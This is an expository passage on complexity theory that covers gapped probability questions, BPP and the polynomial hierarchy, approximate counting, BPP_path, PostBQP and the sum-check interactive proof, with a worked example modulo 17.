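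The middle band also causes trouble when a larger algorithm uses sampling as a subroutine. If the algorithm queries the same circuit twice and p is very close to one half, it may get different answers, however many runs each answer uses. Miloschewsky and colleagues address this by choosing the threshold at random, adapting an existing method for PromiseBPP to quantum computers. They divide the band into k equal intervals and pick one at random for each distinct query. At most one interval contains p, so with probability at least 1 − 1/k the chosen interval lies entirely above or below p, and sampling can reliably determine which. For a band from 1/3 to 2/3 and k = 100, each answer takes about 830,000 runs at 1% error. The number of runs is large but still polynomial, and the answers on inputs that satisfy the promise remain correct.

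### BPP in the polynomial hierarchy

It is not known whether BPP lies in NP, but it does lie in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Lance Fortnow gives the history in *Lautemann's Beautiful Proof* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Michael Sipser first showed that BPP lies in the hierarchy, and Péter Gács then showed that it lies in the second level. Both results appeared in the same paper. Clemens Lautemann later found a proof that is little more than one formula.

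Take a BPP algorithm whose error on inputs of length n is at most 2^-n, and let L be the number of coins it flips. For two strings of L bits, z ⊕ y is the string y with its bits flipped wherever z has a 1. Lautemann's claim is that the answer for an input is yes exactly when the following statement is true:

There are strings z1, …, zL such that, for every string y, the algorithm accepts on at least one of z1 ⊕ y, …, zL ⊕ y.

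The final condition is quick to check, so this is a second-level question.

If the correct answer is yes and the z's are chosen at random, then for any one y the strings zi ⊕ y are random and independent, so the algorithm rejects on all of them with probability at most 2^(-nL). There are 2^L possible y's, so the probability that this happens for at least one y is at most 2^(L − nL). This is below one when n is at least 2, so there is a choice of z's for which, whatever y is, the algorithm accepts on at least one zi ⊕ y.

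If the correct answer is no, then for any fixed z's and a random y, each zi ⊕ y leads to acceptance with probability at most 2^-n, so the probability that at least one does is at most L × 2^-n. This bound is below one for long inputs, so there is some y for which no zi ⊕ y leads to acceptance. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow points out that the inequality fails for short inputs, which need separate treatment. There are only finitely many of them, so a table of answers is enough.

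For example, with n = 100 and L = 10,000, random z's fail with probability at most 2^-990,000 when the answer is yes. When the answer is no, no choice of z's works for more than about one y in 10^26.

The proof depends on the gap because, without one, a set of accepting strings can be too small for the answer to be yes and still large enough for a few shifted copies to cover every string. In the running example, two z's are enough, one that changes nothing and one that flips x3, because x3 is then true in one of the two resulting assignments. The same pair also works for the formula "x3", which is true on exactly half of its assignments and so has no majority.

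BPP is closed under complement, since swapping yes and no leaves the error unchanged, so it also lies in the version of the second level whose questions start with "for every". A reader commenting under the post on Lautemann's proof explains the symmetry with a zero-sum game. One player picks y, the other picks z, and the first wins if the algorithm accepts on y ⊕ z. When the answer is yes, the first player can win at least two thirds of the time by choosing y at random, whatever z is. When the answer is no, the second player can do the same by choosing z at random.

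Lautemann's formula also reduces a two-sided gap to one-sided gaps, where errors are possible for only one of the two answers. For given z's, the promise leaves only two cases, that every y works or that hardly any does, and the z's pass if every y works. Most choices of z's pass when the answer to the original question is yes, and none do when it is no. A deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for one-sided gapped questions could therefore be used twice, first to test given z's and then to find out whether any z's pass. It follows that if every problem in the one-sided promise class can be solved deterministically in polynomial time, so can every problem in PromiseBPP, a theorem by Luca Trevisan and co-authors that Fortnow mentions in Computational Complexity's *My Drunken Theorem* (2025).

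### If PP equaled BPP

Toda's theorem shows that the polynomial hierarchy lies in P^PP. If PP equaled BPP, the hierarchy would therefore lie in P^BPP. This class equals BPP, because a randomized algorithm can replace each oracle query with its own sampling, repeated until the total error over all queries is small. The hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, which contains BPP. Randomized algorithms could also solve every NP-complete problem and compute every exact count in polynomial time.

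Most complexity theorists consider such a collapse very unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out, so the separation of PP from BPP is conditional. P lies in BPP, BPP in PP, and PP in PSPACE, so a proof that BPP ≠ PP would also prove that P ≠ PSPACE, which is still open. If the hierarchy doesn't collapse, then P ≠ NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 3, 2026), Fortnow still listed P versus NP as open and did not expect AI to settle it soon. If P = NP, then BPP and the rest of the hierarchy equal P, but nobody knows whether PP would be any easier.

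P versus BPP is also open. According to *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), an overwhelming number of computer scientists believe the two are equal. Their main reason is a theorem that P = BPP if some problem solvable in exponential time requires exponentially large circuits, because such a hard problem can be used to replace coin flips. Proving such circuit lower bounds is extremely difficult, and removing randomness can require them too. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) works out how fast a deterministic test for whether a constant-degree polynomial is zero must be to imply new lower bounds.

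AI systems proved several related results in the autumn of 2026. In October, OpenAI released a proof that randomness adds no power to algorithms limited to logarithmic memory, which is the small-memory analogue of P = BPP. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of the release's results brought a resolution of P versus NP any closer.

In November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but BPP ≠ PP remains unproved. The VP ≠ VNP result concerns the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products that is as hard to compute as any function in #P. Anthropic's proof shows that circuits limited to addition and multiplication need size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), which is more than any polynomial, to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the exponent in OpenAI's version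 as 5/4 instead of 4/3. Ordinary programs may be much more powerful than such circuits, and Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it remains unknown whether #P functions can be computed in polynomial time. If they can, P, BPP and PP are all equal.

OpenAI also found a faster way to count exactly. Its algorithm, which Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), counts the satisfying assignments of a k-CNF with n variables in time that grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any c above zero. It can therefore answer exact threshold questions about these formulas, although its running time is still far from polynomial. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

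## When a gap is not enough: small and conditional probabilities

Sampling settles a gapped question because the probability itself is promised to be at least a stated distance from the threshold. Other promises sound just as helpful. One is that p is either at least a or at most a/2, where a may be tiny. Another is that a conditional probability, such as the chance of a disease given certain symptoms, is either at least two thirds or at most one third.

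| Kind of gap | Promise | Runs of plain sampling for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | p ≥ 1/2 + ε or p ≤ 1/2 − ε | at most 2.3/ε² |
| Ratio | p ≥ a or p ≤ a/2 | about 70/a |
| Conditional | Pr[A given B] ≥ 2/3 or ≤ 1/3 | about 83/Pr[B] |

With a ratio gap, sampling has to continue until an event of probability a would have turned up dozens of times. With a conditional gap, only the runs in which B happens are informative. Sampling is still fast if the relevant probability, a for a ratio gap or Pr[B] for a conditional gap, is at least 1/n^c for some fixed c. If that probability is close to 2^-n, sampling takes exponentially many runs, even with a wider gap.

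### Telling zero from one in 2^n

A formula with n variables is true with probability 0 if it is unsatisfiable, and with probability at least 2^-n if it is satisfiable. Telling these two cases apart is the satisfiability problem, so it is NP-hard, even though the ratio between the two probabilities is infinite. Any algorithm that estimates the probability to within a factor of two, or even a million, would have to solve this problem. The definition of approximation used in *The weakness of CTC qubits and the power of approximate counting* (O'Donnell and Say, 2016) allows only zero as an approximation of zero.

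NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, but it doesn't imply that a problem takes exponential time. OpenAI's counting algorithm for k-CNFs runs in less than exponential time. But it gives nothing new for NP-complete problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-CNFs adds too many variables, as Fortnow explains on the Computational Complexity blog.

*Upper and Lower Bounds for the Linear Ordering Principle* (Hirsch and Volkovich, 2025) states the general question with a ratio gap as a problem about set sizes. The input is a circuit and a number K, and the promise is that the circuit accepts either at least K inputs or at most K/2. With K = 1 this is satisfiability again, because a circuit that accepts at most 1/2 of an input accepts none. The problem is complete for the promise version of the class SBP, which relaxes BPP by letting the threshold be exponentially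 small. An SBP algorithm accepts with probability at least (1 + ε) times the threshold when the answer is yes, and at most (1 − ε) times the threshold when it is no.

An estimate with a small ratio error usually isn't enough to decide a majority question. For the running example, "(x1 AND x2) OR x3", the true count is 5, so an estimate within a factor of two can be anywhere from 2.5 to 10. That range includes values on both sides of 4, the dividing line for a majority.

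### Approximate counting with an NP oracle

Larry Stockmeyer was the first to realize, according to *BQP, meet NP* (2024), that an NP oracle is enough for approximate counting. The method cuts the set of satisfying assignments roughly in half again and again, using random conditions, and finds out how many cuts it survives. A simplified modern version for a formula F goes as follows:

1. Choose j random parity conditions. Each one takes a random subset of the variables and requires the number of true variables in it to be even, or odd, as a coin flip decides.
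2. Ask the NP oracle whether some satisfying assignment of F meets all j conditions.
3. Repeat both steps with fresh conditions and take the majority answer for this j.
4. Start with j = 0 and raise it until the majority answer is no. The estimate is then 2^j, or zero if the first answer was already no.

This is a form of random hashing. The j parities give every assignment a j-bit label, and the oracle looks for a satisfying assignment with one particular label.

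A given assignment meets each condition with probability one half. If F has N satisfying assignments, the average number that meet all j conditions is μ = N/2^j. In the running example, N = 5, so the averages for j = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625. The first condition might be that x1 and x2 have the same value, which three of the five assignments meet.

Under random parity conditions, any two assignments survive independently of each other, so the variance of the number of survivors is at most its average, μ. This rules out a case that a large average alone would allow, in which most tries leave no survivors and a few leave a great many. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that nothing survives is at most 1/μ. The probability that anything survives is at most μ. The oracle therefore answers yes at least three quarters of the time when 2^j is at most N/4, and at most one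 quarter of the time when 2^j is at least 4N. This additive gap makes a majority vote over a modest number of repetitions reliable. The search stops at a value of 2^j between N/4 and 8N, which gives the count to within a factor of 8.

Stockmeyer's trick makes the estimate more precise. Joining r copies of F with AND, each copy with its own variables, produces a formula with N^r satisfying assignments. If the estimate of N^r is within a factor of 8, its r-th root is within a factor of 8^(1/r) of N, so 22 copies bring the error below 10%. The trick can't give the exact count of a large set, because distinguishing N from N + 1 would take about 2N copies.

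The search over j needn't try every value. *BQP, meet NP* cites a result by Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi that, for a fixed accuracy and error probability, the number of oracle queries only has to grow like log n. Hirsch and Volkovich show that a deterministic binary search also works with an oracle for the set-size problem, even though the oracle may answer anything in the middle band. The exact binary search for a count fails with a gapped oracle, but this search only has to place the count between neighboring powers of two, and there are only about n of those.

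Satisfiability solvers can handle many large formulas, even though satisfiability is hard in the worst case. O'Donnell and Say mention that Gomes, Sabharwal and Selman had some success turning such solvers into approximate counters in a 2006 paper. In theory, an efficient algorithm for satisfiability would also make approximate counting efficient.

### Replacing the oracle with an untrusted prover

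Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser turned hashing into an interactive proof that a set is large. The setting in UIC's *Lecture 20* (2025) is a set S that the prover knows completely and whose members the prover can certify one at a time. The prover claims that S has at least K members. The promise is that otherwise it has at most K/2. One version of the protocol is:

1. The verifier picks j so that 2^j is between 2K and 4K, chooses j random parity conditions and sends them to the prover.
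2. The prover replies with a member of S that meets all the conditions, if there is one.
3. The verifier checks the conditions and checks that the reply belongs to S.

Let μ be K/2^j. If S has at most K/2 members, the probability that any of them meets the conditions is at most μ/2, and the prover can't raise it because it can't produce a member that doesn't exist. If S has at least K members, the probability is at least μ − μ²/2, because the chance that two given members both qualify is small. When 2^j is exactly 2K, the two bounds are 1/4 and 3/8, and about 590 repetitions separate them with 1% error. Hashing has converted a ratio gap, possibly between probabilities near 2^-n, into an additive gap of 1/8.

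Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science apply the protocol to pairs of graphs. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabeling the vertices of one gives the other. For two graphs with n vertices, the protocol uses the set of all pairs consisting of a graph isomorphic to either one and a relabeling that leaves that graph unchanged. This set has n! members if the two graphs are isomorphic and 2 × n! if they are not. With ten vertices, the sizes are 3,628,800 and 7,257,600. A prover can therefore convince the verifier that the graphs are not isomorphic by proving that the set is large.

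The protocol only proves lower bounds. A dishonest prover can always make a large set look small by claiming to have found nothing, but it can't make a small set look large.

The verifier only needs to learn whether one particular item belongs to S, not how S is defined. The protocol therefore still works if an oracle answers that question, such as one that represents human judgment. It also works if the verifier can't test membership on its own but can check a short proof of it.

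The order of the messages matters because a prover who had to write everything down before seeing the conditions could list only polynomially many members, which is little evidence of the size of a set that may have 2^80. Kretschmer (2019), in *QMA Lower Bounds for Approximate Counting*, proved that sending a quantum state in advance doesn't solve this problem either, if the verifier can only test membership through an oracle.

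SBP contains the class MA and lies inside the class AM. In an MA proof, the prover sends a message and the verifier then checks it with random coins, while in an AM proof the verifier tosses the coins first and the prover replies to them. Hirsch and Volkovich call SBP the only known natural class between the two. Kretschmer notes that NP, MA, SBP and AM would all be equal under plausible assumptions about removing randomness. A ratio gap therefore seems to reduce the complexity of a counting question from PP to roughly NP.

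AM proofs are also convenient because the verifier has no secrets. MIT lecture notes use the Goldwasser–Sipser protocol to convert two-round proofs in which the verifier hides its coin flips into constant-round proofs in which it reveals them.

### Counts that are easy to approximate

For some problems, computing the count exactly is #P-hard, but a randomized algorithm can approximate it without an oracle or a prover. This is possible only when it is easy to tell whether the count is zero.

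Formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF) are an example. A DNF formula is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of literals. It is satisfiable unless every term contains both a variable and its negation, which is quick to check. Counting its satisfying assignments exactly is #P-hard, because the negation of a CNF formula can be written directly as a DNF formula, and the two counts add up to 2^n for n variables.

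Plain sampling fails for a DNF whose terms are all long, since a random assignment almost never satisfies any of them. Richard Karp and Michael Luby found a way around this in 1983. A term with k literals, none of them contradictory, is true on exactly 2^(n−k) assignments, so the total over all terms, U, is easy to compute. U overstates the count, because an assignment that satisfies several terms contributes several times. To correct it, the algorithm does the following many times:

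1. Pick a term at random, with probability proportional to the number of assignments that satisfy it.
2. Pick a random assignment that satisfies this term.
3. Record a success if no earlier term in the list is true on the same assignment.

Each satisfying assignment has exactly one first term, so the probability of success is the true count divided by U. In the running example, the DNF has the terms "x1 AND x2", true on two assignments, and "x3", true on four. U is 2 + 4 = 6, and the assignment in which all three variables are true appears twice. The probability of success is 5/6, so the true count is 5/6 × 6 = 5.

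With t terms, the probability of success is at least 1/t, because no assignment contributes more than t times. It is never exponentially small, so sampling can estimate it. For a DNF with 100 terms, a standard bound gives about 159,000 samples for an estimate within 10% of the true value, with a 1% chance of failure, regardless of the number of variables.

The estimate doesn't carry over to CNFs, because subtracting the negation's estimated count from the total doesn't preserve the ratio guarantee. If a CNF is true on only a few assignments, its negation is true on almost all assignments, and a 1% error in the negation's count is far larger than the CNF's own count.

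The permanent of a matrix is another count of this kind. It is the sum, over all ways of choosing one entry from each row and each column, of the product of the chosen entries. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. If the entries are all 0 or 1, the permanent counts perfect matchings, such as the ways to match n workers to n jobs when a 1 means that a worker can do a job. Deciding whether any perfect matching exists is easy, but Valiant proved that counting them is #P-complete.

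Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda showed in 2001 that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the permanent of any matrix without negative entries as closely as desired. Their algorithm walks randomly among perfect matchings and near-perfect ones, which leave one worker and one job unassigned. Near-perfect matchings can be exponentially more common, so an unweighted walk might hardly ever visit a perfect one. The algorithm therefore weights the matchings so that the perfect ones have about as much total weight as the near-perfect ones for any particular unassigned worker and job. There are n² such pairs, so the walk is at a perfect matching about one time in n² + 1. The algorithm starts from the case where every worker can do every job, which has n! perfect matchings, and phases out the forbidden pairs in many small steps. It estimates by sampling the ratio by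 which each step changes the total, then multiplies n! by these ratios.

This would fail if entries could be negative, because large terms can cancel. *GapP, Oracles, and Quantum Supremacy* explains that an NP oracle is enough to approximate a sum of exponentially many non-negative terms, but if some terms are negative, just deciding whether the sum is positive is #P-hard. The margin of a formula, which is the number of satisfying assignments minus the number of unsatisfying ones, is a sum with negative terms. Its sign answers the exact threshold question, so approximating the margin within any factor is as hard as PP.

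### The permanent and VP ≠ VNP

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released on November 23, 2026 concern computing the permanent exactly with a restricted set of operations. An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication, and can reuse intermediate results any number of times. VP consists of the polynomial families of polynomially bounded degree that polynomial-size algebraic circuits compute. VNP consists of sums of such polynomials over all 0-1 settings of some of their variables, and there can be exponentially many settings. The permanent is complete for VNP, so VP ≠ VNP means no polynomial-size algebraic circuits compute it.

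The determinant does have such circuits, although its formula differs from the permanent's only in having minus signs on half of the terms. One consequence, Aaronson points out, is that writing the permanent of an n × n matrix as a determinant requires a matrix of more than polynomial size. The lower bounds apply to all number systems except those of characteristic 2, where plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant. The smallest known circuits for the permanent have about 2^n operations, so the true size could be anywhere between the new lower bounds and about 2^n.

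None of this conflicts with the algorithm of Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda, because that algorithm uses randomness, compares numbers and accepts a small error, whereas an algebraic circuit must compute the exact value, even when some entries are negative.

The theorem rules out one way that PP and BPP could have been equal. If the permanent had small algebraic circuits that were easy to construct and evaluate, an ordinary program could run them on 0-1 matrices to compute exact counts, and PP would equal BPP. But the theorem does not show that the classes differ, because a program can do much more than add and multiply. In an example Fortnow gives on Computational Complexity, a randomized algorithm can easily test whether an algebraic circuit computes the zero polynomial by trying random values, whereas the corresponding question for AND-OR circuits is NP-complete even at depth two.

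VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply even the closest statement about ordinary circuits, which is that polynomial-size circuits of depth around (log n)² can't compute #P functions. That statement wouldn't separate PP from BPP either, because the circuits that replace BPP algorithms can be deeper. Aaronson treats the result VP ≠ VNP as slight evidence that P ≠ NP. His confidence that P ≠ NP had dropped from 97% to 95% after OpenAI's k-CNF algorithm refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, and VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%.

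### A wide conditional gap that is still hard

Let F be a formula with n variables. Choose an assignment at random and flip 2n extra coins. Let B be the event that F is true or all the extra coins land heads. We want the probability that F is true, given B.

If F is unsatisfiable, the answer is 0, because B can then only happen through the coins. (The coins are there so that B is always possible.) If F is true with probability p, which is at least 2^-n when F is satisfiable, then

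Pr[F given B] = p / (p + (1 − p) × 4^-n) ≥ 1 / (1 + 2^-n) ≥ 1 − 2^-n

For the running example, the conditional probability is 320/323, or about 0.99. For the formula "x1 AND x2 AND x3", which has one satisfying assignment out of eight, it is still 64/71, or about 0.90. With a hundred variables, it is either 0 or within 10^-30 of 1. This gap is almost as wide as possible, but deciding which side of it the probability falls on still means deciding whether F is satisfiable.

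Sampling fails here because B is rare. When there is only one satisfying assignment, it takes about 2^n samples for B to occur once. The coin-flipping method for threshold inference has the same problem, since it shrinks a conditional margin of nearly 1/2 to an additive margin of about 2^-(n+1).

The class of problems with a conditional gap is BPP_path. It was originally defined without conditioning, using a randomized machine that may flip more coins on some paths than on others. Every path counts equally, however improbable. The answer is yes if at least two thirds of the paths accept, and no if at most one third do. The machine can give an outcome extra weight by flipping more coins after reaching it. For instance, it can choose a random assignment, reject at once if F is false, and otherwise flip 2n more coins, ignore the results, and accept. Each satisfying assignment then accounts for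 4^n paths and every other assignment for one. The running example has 320 accepting paths and 3 rejecting ones, the same ratio as before.

Han et al. (1997) proved the main bounds on BPP_path in *Threshold Computation and Cryptographic Security*. BPP_path contains every problem that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with about log n queries to an NP oracle. It lies inside PP and inside BPP^NP, the class of problems that randomized polynomial-time algorithms can solve with an NP oracle. It is strictly larger than BPP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. It also contains MA and SBP.

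O'Donnell and Say showed that BPP_path consists of exactly the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with approximate counts that it requests all at once, and that two counts are always enough. The easy direction is that approximate counts suffice for every problem in BPP_path. A conditional probability is the number of outcomes in which both A and B happen, divided by the number in which B happens. Estimating both counts to within a few percent gives the ratio closely enough to tell two thirds from one third, and Stockmeyer's method can produce these estimates with an NP oracle.

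Questions with a conditional gap therefore appear to be easier than PP-complete questions. If BPP_path contained PP, then BPP^NP would too, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse by Toda's theorem.

### Conditioning on a quantum computer

In *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time*, Aaronson studied postselection, the hypothetical power to discard every run in which a chosen event doesn't happen, without counting those runs toward the running time. Adding postselection to classical randomized algorithms gives BPP_path. But adding it to quantum algorithms gives a class that Aaronson named PostBQP and proved equal to PP, even though PostBQP's definition has a gap between two thirds and one third.

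The proof relies on the amplitudes of a quantum state. Each possible outcome has an amplitude, which can be negative, and the outcome's probability is the amplitude squared. Suppose s of the 2^n assignments satisfy F.

1. Evaluating F on all assignments in superposition, and postselecting, leaves a single quantum bit with amplitudes proportional to 2^n − s and s.
2. A further step of interference and postselection turns these into s and c × (2^n − 2s), where the algorithm can choose the positive factor c.
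3. A measurement then tests whether the two amplitudes are equal. If they are, it always succeeds, and if one is zero or they have opposite signs, it succeeds at most half of the time.

If s is less than half of the assignments, both amplitudes are positive, and one of 2n + 1 values of c, spaced by factors of two, makes them nearly equal. The test then succeeds with probability at least 0.97. If s is at least half, the second amplitude is zero or negative, and no choice of c raises the success probability above one half. For a three-variable formula with s = 3, choosing c = √2 gives amplitudes in the ratio 3 to 2.83, and the test succeeds 99.9% of the time. For the running example, with s = 5, the same c gives a ratio of 5 to −2.83, and the test succeeds 7% of the time.

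Aaronson repeats the test n times for each value of c, so a formula with 100 variables takes 20,100 runs, even if the number of satisfying assignments is just one short of half the total. A real quantum computer would have to repeat the computation until the postselected event occurred, which could take exponentially long.

Classical conditioning can magnify a small probability, but it cannot subtract one probability from another, and the exact threshold question depends on the sign of a difference. *A Note on Oracle Separations for BQP* (2016) constructs an oracle relative to which quantum computers without postselection solve a problem outside BPP_path, which is further evidence that classical conditioning cannot replace quantum computing.

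Aaronson also gets a short proof that PP is closed under intersection, a question Gill left open. An algorithm can decide whether two PostBQP computations both have the answer yes by reducing the error of each through repetition, running both, and postselecting on the wanted events of both. The proof needs no quotients of polynomials. The argument fails if the second computation depends on the first one's answer, because the second's postselection could magnify an exponentially small error in that answer into a large one.

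### Approximate inference in Bayesian networks

Exact threshold inference in a Bayesian network is PP-complete. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximate inference is NP-hard in general. Many researchers in artificial intelligence had assumed that approximation took polynomial time.

The construction that turns a formula into a network can also include F's extra coins and the event B. In that network, the probability of F given that B is true is 0 if F is unsatisfiable and nearly 1 if F is satisfiable. Even an estimate that is off by 0.4 would therefore decide whether F is satisfiable. The network has only one observation, so the hardness doesn't depend on having many.

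The difficulty does depend on tables that contain zeros and ones, or probabilities extremely close to them. Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that a randomized algorithm can approximate inference in polynomial time if no table entry is close to 0 or 1 and only a few quantities are observed. The observed values then can't be too improbable, so sampling doesn't need exponentially many attempts to produce them. For example, estimating the probability of a diagnosis from sampled patients is much easier for two common symptoms than for a combination that occurs once in 2^100 patients, even if the symptoms make the diagnosis nearly certain in both cases.

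## How an interactive proof verifies an exact count

The Goldwasser–Sipser protocol can show that a set is large if the set is guaranteed to be either large or at most half that size, but verifying an exact count needs a different method. Suppose a verifier is given a formula F with n variables and a number N, and must check whether F is true on exactly N of its 2^n assignments. The verifier runs in polynomial time, can use random bits, and can question a prover it does not trust.

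Until the end of 1989, most theorists thought this was impossible. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) recall in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that interactive proofs were generally believed to handle little beyond NP and to be unable even to show that a formula is unsatisfiable, which is the case N = 0. Babai reports in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* that Noam Nisan announced an interactive proof for the permanent by e-mail on November 27, 1989. It used several provers, kept apart so that they could not coordinate their answers. By December 11, Nisan, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and Howard Karloff had a version with a single prover.

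Their method became the sum-check protocol, which verifies the sum of a polynomial over exponentially many points. They first applied it to permanents. Babai and Fortnow, and separately Adi Shamir, soon found a simpler version that directly verifies the number of satisfying assignments of a formula.

### Turning a formula into a polynomial

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Three rules then turn any formula into a polynomial, a step known as arithmetization:

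- NOT a becomes 1 − a.
- a AND b becomes ab.
- a OR b becomes a + b − ab.

The third rule follows from the other two, because "a OR b" means the same as "NOT (NOT a AND NOT b)". For the running example, "(x1 AND x2) OR x3", the rules give

g(x1, x2, x3) = x3 + x1x2 − x1x2x3

This polynomial is 1 on the five satisfying assignments and 0 on the other three, so its values on all eight add up to 5. For any formula, the number of satisfying assignments is the sum of its polynomial over all 0-1 values of the variables. The sum still has 2^n terms, so rewriting the formula as a polynomial saves no work by itself. But the polynomial, unlike the formula, can also be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1, and the protocol depends on these values.

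Each variable's degree in the polynomial is at most the number of times the variable appears in the formula, so the degrees sum to at most the formula's length. The verifier evaluates the polynomial at a point by working through the formula step by step, as it would with truth values. This avoids multiplying the polynomial out, which could produce exponentially many terms. Circuits can reuse intermediate results, so the degree can double at every step, as it does in a chain of squarings. Cook's reduction avoids this problem by turning a circuit into a formula with the same number of satisfying assignments.

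Equivalent formulas can give different polynomials. The running example is also "(x1 OR x3) AND (x2 OR x3)", which becomes

(x1 + x3 − x1x3)(x2 + x3 − x2x3)

This polynomial agrees with g whenever the variables are 0 or 1, but it contains the square of x3 and differs from g elsewhere. Either polynomial works for verifying the count, as long as the prover and the verifier use the same one.

For g, the verifier can find the acceptance probability without a prover by setting every variable to one half, which gives 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 = 5/8. This works for any polynomial in which no variable has a degree above one, because the average of such a polynomial over all 0-1 points equals its value at the midpoint. The second polynomial gives 9/16 at the same point, which is wrong. Every formula has a polynomial with no variable of degree above one, obtained by replacing each square or higher power of a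 variable with the variable itself. But nobody knows how to evaluate that polynomial efficiently at the midpoint for formulas in general, which would mean computing the exact probability. The verifier therefore keeps the polynomial it can evaluate and gets the sum from the prover.

### Why the field has more than 2^n elements

All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so only remainders after division by p matter. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 then form a finite field, in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. Working in a finite field keeps the numbers short and lets the verifier choose one uniformly at random. It also ensures that a nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots. This can fail when the modulus isn't prime. For example, X² − 1 has four roots modulo 8 (1, 3, 5 and 7).

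The disadvantage is that a remainder may not determine the count. Modulo 5, the count of the running example is 0, the same as for an unsatisfiable formula. A formula with n variables can have any count from 0 to 2^n, and these all have different remainders only if p is larger than 2^n. Oded Goldreich (2024), in *Arithmetization in probabilistic proof systems*, accordingly takes a field with more than 2^n elements and fewer than, say, 2^(n+1). There is always a prime in that range, and it has only n + 1 binary digits. (A prover could instead verify the remainders modulo several smaller primes, which together determine the count, but one large prime is simpler.)

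The field should be the integers modulo a large prime. In a field with 2^k elements, 1 + 1 = 0, so the sum would reveal only whether the count is odd or even. The verifier can look for a suitable prime by testing random numbers. In the protocol of Lund and colleagues, the prover instead supplies the prime and a short proof that it is prime.

In a large field, a difference on a single assignment becomes visible almost everywhere. The formulas "(x1 AND x2 AND … AND x99) OR x100" and "x100" differ on only one of their 2^100 assignments. The difference between their polynomials is

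x1x2…x99(1 − x100)

which is zero only if one of the first 99 variables is 0 or the last one is 1. If the variables take random values modulo a prime above 2^100, the probability of this is less than 10^-28, so evaluating both polynomials at one random point almost certainly tells them apart. It doesn't reveal how many satisfying assignments either formula has, however, and for that the verifier needs the prover.

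### The protocol, round by round

The prover first claims that the sum of g over all 0-1 values of its variables is N. The protocol then runs one round for each variable.

1. In round 1, the prover sends a polynomial h1(X) in a single variable. It should be the sum of g(X, x2, …, xn) over all 0-1 values of x2 to xn. The verifier checks that the degree of h1 is no higher than the degree of x1 in g, and that h1(0) + h1(1) = N. It then picks a random field element r1, called a challenge, and sends it to the prover.
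2. In round 2, the prover sends h2(X), which should be the sum of g(r1, X, x3, …, xn) over all 0-1 values of x3 to xn. The verifier checks the degree again, checks that h2(0) + h2(1) = h1(r1), and replies with a random r2.
3. The later rounds follow the same pattern. Each one replaces another variable by a random number, and the two values of the new polynomial at 0 and 1 have to add up to the previous polynomial's value at the last challenge.
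4. After round n, no variables are left. The verifier picks rn, evaluates g(r1, r2, …, rn) on its own, and accepts if the result equals hn(rn).

If any check fails, the verifier rejects.

The first check splits the sum into the part where x1 is 0 and the part where x1 is 1. Verifying both parts separately would double the number of claims in every round, reaching 2^n after n rounds. The random challenge avoids this by replacing the claims about h1(0) and h1(1) with a single claim about h1(r1).

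Lund and colleagues used the same idea for permanents. The permanent of a matrix is the sum of its first-row entries, each multiplied by the permanent of a smaller matrix, so a claim about one permanent becomes claims about several smaller ones. To merge the claims about two matrices C and D, the verifier asks for the permanent of C + x(D − C) as a polynomial in x, which equals the permanent of C at x = 0 and the permanent of D at x = 1. The verifier then picks a random x and continues with the resulting matrix. An N × N matrix takes N − 1 expansions and N(N − 1)/2 mergers.

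The verifier has no secrets, since it sends only random numbers as challenges. The proof relies on the prover having to commit to each polynomial before it learns the next challenge.

### The running example modulo 17

Suppose that p = 17, which is larger than 8, and that an honest prover claims that the running example has 5 satisfying assignments.

**Round 1.** The prover adds up g(X, x2, x3) over the four settings of x2 and x3. The terms are 0, 1, X and 1, so it sends the polynomial 2 + X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, as required. The verifier's challenge is 3, and the polynomial's value at 3 is 2 + 3 = 5.

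In **round 2**, x1 = 3, and the terms for x3 = 0 and x3 = 1 are 3X and 1, so the prover sends their sum, 1 + 3X. This polynomial equals 1 at X = 0 and 4 at X = 1, which again add up to 5. The challenge is 5, and the polynomial equals 16 at X = 5.

**Round 3.** With x1 = 3 and x2 = 5, the polynomial g is X + 15 − 15X, or 15 − 14X. The prover sends this modulo 17, as 15 + 3X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 15 and 18, which sum to 33, or 16 modulo 17. The challenge is 4, and the polynomial's value at 4 is 27, or 10 modulo 17.

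In the final evaluation, the verifier computes g(3, 5, 4) = 4 + 15 − 60 = −41. Adding 51, a multiple of 17, gives 10. The two values agree, so the verifier accepts.

An honest prover passes every check whatever the challenges are, so the verifier never rejects a true claim.

### What happens to a false claim

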